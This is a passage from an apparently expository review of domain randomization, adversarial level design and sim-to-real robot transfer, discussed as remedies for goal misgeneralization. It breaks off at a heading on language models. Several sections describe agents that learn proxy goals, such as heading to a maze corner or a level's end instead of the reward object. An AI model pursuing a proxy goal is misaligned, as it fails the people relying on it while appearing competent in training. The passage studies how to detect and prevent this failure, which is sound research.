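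Two of these games needed 10%, while 2% was enough in CoinRun. CoinRun might need even less, since 2% was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried. The theorem gives no reason to expect a common threshold, because it compares $\alpha$ with the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which depends on the game, the network and the length of training. The games also differ in how easily an agent discovers its mistake. An agent running right in CoinRun often bumps into a moved coin, while a mouse on its way to a corner may never go near the cheese. This could explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested it directly.

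These percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models. The networks in these experiments were small and started from random weights, so they had no earlier training that might favour one goal over another. A pretrained model may already be inclined towards the intended goal, or towards a proxy, before fine-tuning begins. The required share could therefore be higher or lower, and these experiments don't show which.

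### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared plain randomization with *unsupervised environment design*, a family of methods in which a program keeps changing the training levels in response to the agent's performance. The versions they used search for high-regret levels to approximate the minimax regret objective.

The simpler method is a form of prioritized level replay, or PLR, that keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two-thirds of its rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, has the agent play them without learning from them, estimates the agent's regret in each one, and stores those with the highest estimates. In the other rounds, it picks levels from the store, favouring high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. If 1 level in 1,000 has the cheese moved and the agent ignores it, that level gets a high estimate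 and can come up in training repeatedly.

The more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training on stored levels, it makes copies of them with 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and stores the copies that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could turn one maze with moved cheese into many similar mazes, which gave the agent much more practice, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

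Both methods need the best possible reward in each level to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. One calculates the best reward exactly, for instance by finding the shortest path to the cheese, which is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic task. The other uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in that level.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, where plain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even 1 in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. The regret-based methods did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer, since PLR can only replay levels that the generator has already produced. They also took roughly twice as long to train. Some of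 the better agents still had particular squares where they failed to find the cheese.

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization in keys and chests. Suppose the best possible reward in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests is about 3. An agent that wastes time on keys averages 1 there and has never scored above 1.2, so its true regret is about 2 but its estimated regret is only 0.2. In a level with plenty of chests, the same agent might average 2 and have scored 3 once by luck, so its estimated regret is 1. The method keeps this ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent.

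Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what happened, because chests are so scarce in the distinguishing levels that an agent rarely gets a high score there by chance. PLR had the same problem, but ACCEL's flexibility seems to have made the problem worse, presumably because ACCEL also filled its store with edited copies of the wrong levels. ACCEL did well in this game with exact regret, which suggests that the estimates were the cause.

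They also tried adversaries that searched for levels with low reward instead of high regret. In the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels were then mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

In one variant, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the balance of keys and chests. The agents then learned the intended goal even when the generator produced no levels that distinguished it from the proxy. But the experimenters knew the proxy and could choose edits that would expose it. If the edits had only changed walls, ACCEL could not have moved any cheese out of the corner, however long it ran.

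A language model might help find the proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training, gave GPT-4 Turbo recordings of its behaviour and asked how the agent might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 Turbo's response identified that the training mazes did not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching its usual location. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which runs were better, and trained a reward model on those judgements. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward.

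The new reward improved the agent's performance in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes tested. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training, so the reward could never penalize the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

The reward in all these games is also easy to get right, so the experiments don't test what happens when the evaluator makes mistakes in exactly the levels that distinguish the goals.

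### The diversity hypothesis

Varied training may also change what a network represents internally. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent and found parts of the network that responded to recognizable objects like coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They found these only in a layer that dealt with whole objects, which are also what the game rearranges to randomize its levels. This led them to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that a network develops features people can understand at a given level of detail, such as that of whole objects, only if its training data vary enough at that level, and that enough variety will usually produce them. They reasoned that a network trained on little variety can succeed by memorizing and doesn't need general features.

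In one experiment, researchers trained game-playing agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. On average, they judged about 20% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, and 84% after 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%.

The judgements were very noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Making the game's graphics more varied did not noticeably improve the pictures they generated to show what parts of the network respond to. They suspect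 that an agent could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts, such as small patterns of pixels, so variety may help only when the task requires the network to handle that variety.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun. The networks had low error on test data, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. This is evidence against the idea that varied data usually produce the right features. However, these networks learned to predict reward rather than to play the game, and the tools used to study them did not clearly show what they were computing.

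Even if the hypothesis is true, the agent may not have the right goal. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature that affected their agent's predictions. At one point the agent's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. But the coin was always at the end of the level in their training too, so the agent could have learned to recognize it whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues applied similar tools to their own agent and found that its critic responded to the end wall at least as strongly as to the coin.

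## What transfers from simulation to real robots

Domain randomization has had its clearest practical success in robotics. Training on a physical robot is slow and wears out the hardware, so designers often train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real machine. Every simulator gets some things wrong, such as how a surface grips or how long a motor takes to respond. According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi proposed in 1997 that a controller that works reliably in a noisy simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate the simulation is. Physical trials since then support the narrower claim that randomization helps when it covers the simulator's errors.

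### Finding objects in camera images

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained neural networks to locate simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. The training pictures came from a crude renderer and were not meant to look realistic. For each picture, the program gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, changed the lights, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten other objects. They hoped that, after enough of this variety, the network would process a real photograph as one more variation.

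On 480 real photographs, the networks' estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. A robot arm using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. None of the networks had trained on real images of the task. Some started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, but those trained from scratch did about as well once they had enough simulated pictures.

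Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variety at a time. When they left other objects out of the training pictures, the error on cluttered photographs rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while the error for an object alone on the table hardly changed. Fixing the camera in place raised the error for an object alone from 1.3 cm to 2 cm, and leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

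*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) compared such choices more systematically, using networks that estimated an object's position and orientation. As the quality of the rendered training images rose from the lowest of eight levels to the highest, the average error across the image plane fell from 4.4 cm to 0.5 cm, mostly because of added directional lights. Realism therefore still helps, even when the camera and colours vary. In a second experiment, with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter, networks did best after training with both random textures and random extra objects, and the extra objects mattered more for estimating position.

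### Pushing a puck and turning a block

A policy that moves objects also has to cope with errors in the simulated physics. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 settings, including the friction of the puck and the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm. These are the success rates on the real arm:

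| Policy | Randomization in training | Success | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Everything | 89% | 28 |
| With memory | All but arm masses | 64% | 22 |
| With memory | All but puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| With memory | All but time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| With memory | All but sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Without memory | Everything | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory | Nothing | 0% | 10 |

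The policy that succeeded 89% of the time had both randomized training and memory, and the one that succeeded 0% of the time had neither, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of randomization. Among policies without memory, the success rate was 67% with randomization and 0% without it, still a large difference. Variation in timing and sensor noise mattered more than variation in the arm's mass, although the noise result rests on only 12 trials. The best policy did just as well when the experimenters stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

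*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) trained five policies in simulation, each with different kinds of randomization, to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand to one target orientation after another. The score was the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or got stuck. Each policy was tested in ten trials on the same physical hand, alternating with the others. With all the randomization, the median score was 13. It fell to 2 without randomized physics, to 2 without the extra effects that the basic simulator leaves out, and to 0 with no randomization.

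Removing sensor noise from training made less difference, with a median of 8.5, when the hand used a motion-capture system that had very little noise. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out sensor noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Training with sensor noise helped much more when the robot's own sensors were noisy.

The policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice with full randomization, compared with about three years without any. It was still unreliable on the real hand, where its ten scores ranged from 1 to 50, compared with a median of 50 in simulation.

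### Ranges that widen by themselves

Choosing so many ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Each setting has a lower and an upper limit, and both start at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot where possible. The algorithm repeatedly picks one limit, such as the upper limit for gravity, and runs the policy with that setting at its limit and the others drawn at random. It moves the limit outwards if the policy's average score is high enough, and back in if the score is too low. By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although real gravity is about 9.8.

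The designers still decide which settings vary and what score is good enough. After the initial measurements, the procedure never checks the ranges against the real robot, so they reflect what the policy can handle rather than what it will encounter.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on the earlier block task by training two policies with the same network architecture for about 14 days each, one on the hand-picked ranges from 2018 and the other on automatic ranges. The two did about equally well in simulation, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 targets respectively. On the real hand, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the hand had changed since 2018 and nobody had retuned the old ranges. A much longer run with automatic ranges averaged 32.

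For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the solution and the policy only carried out the moves. The best policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten attempts at a fixed sequence of 43 steps, it got at least halfway six times and finished twice. These attempts used a cube with internal sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system used cameras to measure this as well, the policy got halfway twice and never finished.

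A policy trained for two weeks with automatically chosen randomization ranges averaged 3.8 steps on the cube, compared with 1.8 for a policy with hand-picked ranges. The best policy averaged 26.8. It had wider ranges and far more training than the two-week policy, so the cube results don't show how much of the improvement came from the ranges.

The effect of randomization on the camera network is easier to isolate. Randomization raised the network's error in judging the cube's orientation from about 4 degrees to 6.5 in simulation, but reduced it from 129 degrees to 7.8 on real images. Testing only in simulation would therefore have favored the network trained without randomization, which failed on real images.

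### Adapting from recent history

In theory, a policy with memory can infer which environment it is in and adjust, and the robot results fit this. Memory raised the success rate from 67% to 89% in the puck task and the median score from about 3 to 13 in the first block experiments. However, the block trials with and without memory took place at different times.

Akkaya and colleagues used 10,000 simulated trials with the cube to test whether the policy adapts as it runs. The policy flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first try. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled one of the hand's joints, it failed more often at first and then gradually less. In more than 80% of cases, a small network that read only the policy's memory could tell whether the cube was larger than average, but it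 did little better than chance at judging the cube's weight. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that weight matters less for this task, which would mean the policy mostly keeps track of what helps it earn reward.

Walking robots use the same idea. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes *rapid motor adaptation*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021. One network uses the robot's recent movements to estimate a short numerical summary of its physical circumstances, such as the friction of the ground or the load it carries. The policy uses this summary to choose the robot's actions. On a four-legged robot, the adjustment took a fraction of a second. In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues got the humanoid robot Digit to walk outdoors without real-world practice. Their policy was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It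 used the history of observations and actions to adjust to disturbances without further training.

This kind of adaptation depends on variety in training, because training rewards a policy for estimating friction only if friction varies. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) reports that a policy trained with objects of fixed size, mass and friction did much worse than one trained with randomized objects, especially under conditions outside the training range.

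Training has since become much faster. Simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor can train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Simulation-trained policies now control humanoids that copy a person's movements, and one beat human champions at drone racing. The racing system also used recordings of real flights to correct its simulator, and several other recent systems make similar corrections. He and Xu note that separating the benefits of randomization, simulator corrections and adaptation would take matched experiments, so the success of a whole system is weak evidence for any one of them.

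### Simulation alongside real demonstrations

Many newer policies start from a large pretrained network called a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, fine-tuned two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, for four tabletop tasks on a real arm. People operated the arm to record 20 to 50 demonstrations of each task, and a program generated 1,000 more in simulation. Shi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations with a method that adds reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. During this extra stage, the model also keeps imitating the real demonstrations, so that it doesn't lose what it learned from them. Training minimizes

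$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}),$$

where the first term falls as simulated reward rises, the second falls as the model imitates the real demonstrations more closely, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The average success rates on the real arm were:

| Fine-tuning | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9% | 27% |
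| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% |
| Both, then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64% | 66% |

The extra stage also gave the models far more simulated experience than the 1,000 demonstrations did, which could explain part of the gain. Shi and colleagues checked this on the drawer-opening task by using supervised fine-tuning on recordings from a strong reinforcement-learning policy, and reinforcement learning still did better.

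They also tested whether visual variety alone would be enough. They trained π0.5 without real demonstrations to pick up and place objects in a simulator with 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds. It succeeded in 11% of real-world attempts, compared with 81% for the full method and 6% for a model trained only in the ordinary simulator. This modest amount of visual randomization couldn't replace real demonstrations here, but 21 of each may have been too few, since Tobin and colleagues needed about 1,000 sets of textures for a simpler task.

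### How strong the evidence is

He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them (78.4%), the conditions being compared differed in what was transferred and in no other important way. Only 15 papers (8.1%) also reported the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. The figures for the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality were similar, at 79.1% and 7.0%.

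No independent replication was found for any of the 185 claims. A replication counted only if a group sharing no authors with the original paper repeated the same comparison under closely similar conditions. One person did most of the grading, and the papers are not a random sample, so the percentages describe this collection and not robotics as a whole.

Small numbers of trials matter less when the effect is large. Without memory, Peng and colleagues' arm succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts with randomization and 0 of 10 without randomization, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate on the full Rubik's cube sequence is much less certain, since two successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

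The closest thing to a replication came from OpenAI itself, when Akkaya and colleagues ran the original 2018 block policy on their updated hand. Its average score fell from 18.8 to 4.0, which they attribute to changes in the hand and the simulator. Several laboratories have found that randomization helps on different robots, but any particular score may depend heavily on the condition of one machine.

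### Which goal the robot learned

In nearly all these trials, the task is the same in simulation and in reality. Peng and colleagues rewarded the simulated arm for getting the puck close to the target and judged the real arm by the same standard. Success therefore shows that a skill still works after a change in appearance or physics, but it seldom shows which of two goals the policy had learned, because the real test rarely includes a situation where the two goals require different actions. When π0.5 closed the drawer in every real attempt, for example, it might have learned to close drawers or to push anything that sticks out.

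In some of these experiments, the designers avoided the problem of the coin at the right-hand end by varying the goal. The puck's target and the block's required orientation changed at random, and the policy received each new target as an input. A policy that always pushed the puck to the same place would have earned little reward in training.

The object detection studies come closer to testing for shortcuts. Alghonaim and Johns kept the target's colour within 10% of its real colour during training, and their network missed the target when another object of the same colour was present. Tobin and colleagues gave the target a random colour in every training picture, and their networks could find it next to objects of the same colour. The studies differ in other ways, but their results probably differ because colour identified the target only in Alghonaim and Johns's training pictures.

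## What fails on robots, and the assumptions in the ranges

Randomization can prepare a policy only for differences the simulator can produce. A simulator represents some physical effects as adjustable settings and leaves others out, and varying the settings doesn't add the missing effects. Some robots have fallen over for this reason, even after training with plenty of random disturbance.

### Effects missing from the simulator

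In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers for Minitaur, a four-legged robot. In their first simulator, motors stayed stable under settings that make real motors oscillate, and commands and sensor readings arrived instantly, whereas the real controller typically had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds. When they ran a controller from this simulator on the robot, the robot fell immediately.

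They then compared training in the original simulator, training with random pushes added, and training with random pushes, a better motor model and realistic delays. They trained 100 controllers with different settings and random seeds, and ran the best three on the robot three times each. The best controllers from all three kinds of training did well in simulation, but only those trained with the better motor model and delays did about as well on the robot. Random pushes teach a controller to regain its balance, but a delay disturbs every step in a systematic way, and the original simulator had nothing like it.

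Randomization helped once the simulator was better. With randomized training and only four inputs describing the body's tilt and rotation, all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall. Adding the eight motor angles as inputs raised the scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot. Tan and colleagues think a larger set of inputs makes it easier to overfit to unimportant details of the simulator.

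For some robots, nobody can write down a good enough motor model. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors move the joints through springs. They trained a network on data from the real robot to predict the torque each command would produce, then added the network to the simulator. Policies trained in this simulator broke ANYmal's speed record by 25% and could get the robot back on its feet after a fall. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) randomized friction and body mass on another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, and reports significant trouble with transfer until the simulator included a learned motor model.

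### Ranges that are too wide

If a designer doesn't know the real conditions and makes every range as wide as possible, the robot can end up slower than it needs to be. Suppose a policy without memory can either run at 1.2 metres per second, which makes the robot fall on slippery floors, or walk at 0.8 metres per second on any floor. If a share $q$ of the training floors is slippery, running averages $1.2(1-q)$ metres per second, so walking is better once $q$ exceeds one third. If the real floor always has good grip, walking makes the robot a third slower without preventing any falls.

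Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, measured a loss of this kind on Laikago, another four-legged robot. Its top trotting speed was 1.1 metres per second after ordinary training and 0.9 after randomized training, both in simulation and on the real robot. Tan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation when they varied their robot's inertia, its resistance to changes in rotation, from half to one and a half times the normal value. The randomized controller performed about equally well across this range, while the controller trained without randomization had higher peak performance but could do much worse when the inertia differed from its training value.

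Ranges can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.20 with ranges the researchers had tuned. The choice of ranges hardly affected sideways movement or turning, so the best width may depend on which part of the task a designer measures.

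*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that strong randomization makes training diverge, so it widens the randomization ranges only once the policy succeeds often enough.

### When randomization is unnecessary

Xie and colleagues' main finding was that Laikago didn't need randomized physics. Policies trained without it could trot and pace on the real robot, although earlier work with Laikago had failed to transfer such movements directly. The policies could also handle larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain. In simulation, they tolerated delays of about 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. One trotting policy carried an extra 10 kilograms on the real robot, while the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically off by less than 5%.

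To find out why earlier attempts had failed, Xie and colleagues undid two of their own design choices, one at a time. In one test they removed the body's velocity from the policy's inputs, and in the other they made the motors hold their target positions more stiffly. In both cases the policies failed on the robot, with or without randomization. Without the velocity input, the policy couldn't sense the robot drifting sideways and so couldn't correct the drift, even after training with sideways pushes.

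Randomizing a property in training sometimes made policies less robust to changes in it. In simulation, pacing policies without the velocity input could carry about 18 extra kilograms after ordinary training, but only 9 after training that varied the body's mass by 20% either way. The randomized policies tolerated 38 milliseconds of delay instead of 12, but this was of little use on a robot with a delay under 4 milliseconds. Each average comes from three policies, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

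Varying the delay alone worked much better. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and recommend varying only the features that cause trouble in tests. The puck-pushing arm did need randomization, probably because its simulator matched the real machine much less closely. Xie and colleagues expect bigger differences between simulation and reality for more dynamic movements such as running and jumping.

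Training in calmer conditions can even prepare agents better for noisy ones. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, random noise changed the probabilities of what happened next, so that a ghost might make an otherwise impossible move. In several games, agents trained without the noise beat agents trained with it when both were tested with it. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player may learn the basics faster indoors, away from the wind.

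The effect tended to appear when both groups of agents had tried nearly the same actions in the same situations. When their experience differed more, the agents trained with noise usually did better. Noise may therefore make learning harder without adding useful experience. The games were small, and the main experiments used simple learners that store a separate value for each action in each situation. Bono and colleagues leave open whether robots would show the same effect.

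### A safety limit that fails in reality

Besides a reward, designers often give a robot a safety limit, such as a maximum expected number of collisions. *SPiDR* contains a counterexample in which randomized training meets such a limit in every simulator but exceeds it in reality, even though every simulator is close to the real system.

The robot chooses once, at the start, between actions A and B, and then stays in one of two states forever. In the active state it earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of cost at every step, and in the idle state it does neither. In every simulator, A leads to the active state with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ and B with probability $\frac12$. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$.

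Later steps count for less, with the cost $t$ steps after the start weighted by $\gamma^t$. Reaching the active state therefore leads to a total cost of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The numbers below also assume $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 4.95 on expected cost.

| Action | Expected cost in simulation | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
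| A | 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 | 0.60 × 9 = 5.40 |
| B | 0.50 × 9 = 4.50 | 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 |

The expected reward equals the expected cost here, so training selects A, which has the higher expected reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. In reality A exceeds the limit, and only B is safe. Giving some simulators more weight can't help, because they all have the same error.

The excess is $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks as the simulators improve and grows if costs far in the future count for more. A small excess may be acceptable for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. The failure occurs because more reward always brings more cost in this example, so training uses the whole allowance and leaves no margin for error.

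The paper's remedy is to add a margin where the simulators seem unreliable. For each situation and action, the program runs several randomized simulators one step ahead and calculates the variance $v$ of the predicted states. It then trains with the cost $c + \lambda v$ in place of $c$, where $\lambda$ sets the amount of caution. The researchers tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1. On both, plain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while the new method stayed within it. The car also did its task better with the new method, because the more cautious policy was less likely to overshoot the target.

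Variance among simulators is an imperfect measure of their error. If every simulator predicts the same wrong outcome with certainty, the variance is zero and so is the extra margin. The safety proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always vary somewhat and that reality is close to the simulated range.

### What the designer assumes

Each of these failures goes back to a judgement the designer made about what the real world would be like. The training distribution acts as a prior that builds this judgement into the policy. The designer chooses which features vary, over what range, with what weights, and which vary independently. Three of the ten features that Tan and colleagues randomized for Minitaur illustrate these choices.

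| Feature | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80% to 120% of the measured value | They had taken a robot apart and weighed it |
| Floor friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 | Typical for rubber feet on carpet |
| Delay | 0 to 40 milliseconds | The robot's computer doesn't keep exact time |

Randomizing a feature assumes that it should not matter to the task. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe this in causal terms in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*. Changing a table's colour while keeping the reward the same signals to the learning algorithm that the colour is irrelevant. The variation doesn't have to look realistic to have this effect, but it does harm if it changes something that defines the task. For example, if a robot has to reach a red target and the program also changes the target's colour, the images no longer match the reward.

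Unlike colour, friction changes what the robot's actions do. In varying it, Tan and colleagues treated the goal of running fast without wasting energy as the same on every carpet, though the best way to run may differ. Mozifian and colleagues suggest that even unrealistically extreme friction could be useful, but their proof doesn't apply to friction because it covers only changes that don't affect the reward or what actions do. The results with wide ranges on legged robots are a reason for more caution.

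Some visible differences between simulation and the real world are worth keeping. The book *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study of policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. In that study, the best policies could tell the two kinds of data apart, and a modest visual difference between the two helped. A designer who removes every such difference assumes that the right action is the same in simulation and in the real world.

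The ranges determine which conditions the policy is trained to handle. Minitaur's training never includes a friction coefficient of 0.3, so it doesn't cover a smooth wet floor. That was reasonable for a robot that would run on carpet, but someone who later uses the same policy in a kitchen relies on an assumption they may never have seen. The width of each range also partly reflects how much the team knew about the robot. Mass has a narrow range because they had weighed the parts, while inertia, which they had only estimated, has a range of 50% to 150%.

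Within a range, the probability given to each value determines how much it affects the result. Tan and colleagues drew every value in a range with equal probability, so only 10% of training used delays between 15 and 19 milliseconds, where their measurements of the real delay usually fell, and more than half used longer delays. *Physical AI* warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution gives almost no probability to values near it. A bell-shaped distribution centred on 17 milliseconds would give more practice at normal delays and less at unusual ones.

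According to Muratore and colleagues, the vast majority of methods draw each feature independently. For Minitaur, a friction coefficient below 0.6 occurs in about 13% of episodes, a mass above 115% in 12.5%, and a delay above 35 milliseconds in 12.5%. With independent draws, all three occur together in only about 1 episode in 480. A policy that earned nothing in those episodes would lose roughly 0.2% of its average reward. But the combination could be common in use, for instance if the robot has a slow computer and carries heavy loads over a smooth floor.

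Independent draws can also create situations that make no sense. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, a program changes the size of each cube in a stack but not its position, so some cubes overlap and others float in the air. Minitaur's ranges allow a body with 80% of the normal mass and 150% of the normal inertia, although a real change in load would usually raise both or lower both. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can "teach the wrong invariances" and advises designers to preserve dependencies between features.

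For goals, however, breaking a dependency can be necessary, as with the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun. The coin and the wall go together only because of how someone wrote the level generator, whereas physics links mass and inertia. Randomization doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of correlation, so the designer has to know which ones to keep.

Some assumptions lie outside the ranges. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained their robot for stunts on a digital copy of an obstacle course, on which they had painted the desired path by hand. They note that the course's shape and the painted markings both substantially influenced the robot's behavior.

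### Ways of setting the ranges

He and Xu observe that ranges in robotics "stay largely empirical", meaning designers mostly find them by trial and error. Fickinger and colleagues describe the original practice as choosing broad ranges that look reasonable and weighting every value equally. Several methods replace part of this judgement with data or a rule, but each depends on a different judgement.

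SimOpt, introduced in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), uses recordings from the real robot. It trains a policy on the current distribution, runs it on the robot, and runs it again in simulators with various settings. It then changes the distribution so that the simulated movements resemble the real ones more closely. If $\phi$ describes the current distribution and $\phi'$ the new one, each update solves

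$$\min_{\phi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi'}}\left[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\phi'} \,\|\, p_{\phi}) \le \delta,$$

where $\tau_\xi$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real recordings and $D$ measures how much they differ. The condition on the right stops the distribution from changing too much at once. The method doesn't need a reward on the real robot.

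SimOpt still requires judgement, now in choosing $D$ and the conditions under which the robot makes the recordings. If $D$ measures only the arm's movement, the fitted simulator can move the arm correctly and the object incorrectly. If every recording comes from one carpeted room, the fitted friction will suit that room. The fitting also doesn't separate the intended goal from a proxy, because it compares only movements, not their purpose.

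BayRn, which Muratore and colleagues developed, trains a policy in simulation, measures its reward on the real robot, and uses the scores so far to choose the next distribution to try. Because it selects distributions by real-world reward, the simulator needn't be realistic if the resulting policy works. The choice of distribution therefore depends on what the real tests cover. If the coin were at the right-hand end in all of them, running right would get a perfect score, and policies trained with moved coins would score no higher. The robot also has to run unfinished policies, which Muratore and colleagues consider the most likely point of failure for methods of this kind.

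EPOpt maximizes average reward over the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth, instead of over all episodes. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin earns 0.2 in the 1% of levels where the coin is off the usual path, and 1 in all others. Ignoring the coin lowers its average reward by 0.008 over all levels, but by 0.08 over the worst tenth, so correcting the mistake improves EPOpt's training objective ten times as much. The designer has to decide how large this worst group should be. If the coin is unreachable in a tenth of the levels, those levels fill the whole group and the agent learns nothing from the moved coins, much as in the maze experiments where an adversary searched for low reward. Muratore and colleagues note that EPOpt's evaluation used only simulated tasks.

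Automatic widening, the method behind the robot hand's Rubik's cube policy, expands a range once the policy reaches a set score, so designers have to choose that score instead of the ranges. *HORIZON* (2026) goes further by testing robots under conditions more extreme than any they would normally meet. In one mode, it widens one group of features at a time, such as contact with the ground or the shape of the body, so that designers can trace a failure to its cause. Muratore and colleagues think that methods using only simulated data are less flexible and generally less effective than those that use real data.

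DrEureka has a language model propose both the reward and the ranges. He and Xu report that its designs matched those of human experts, and that it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no hand-tuned solution for comparison. The judgement now comes from the language model and from whoever writes its instructions. If the model misunderstands the task, both the reward and the ranges could be wrong, and the training contexts might then fail to reveal the error in the reward. He and Xu leave open whether this approach suits choices that affect safety.

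All of these methods work with the features the simulator can vary. None would have given Minitaur a realistic delay if nobody had added delay to the simulator.

### The counterpart for language models

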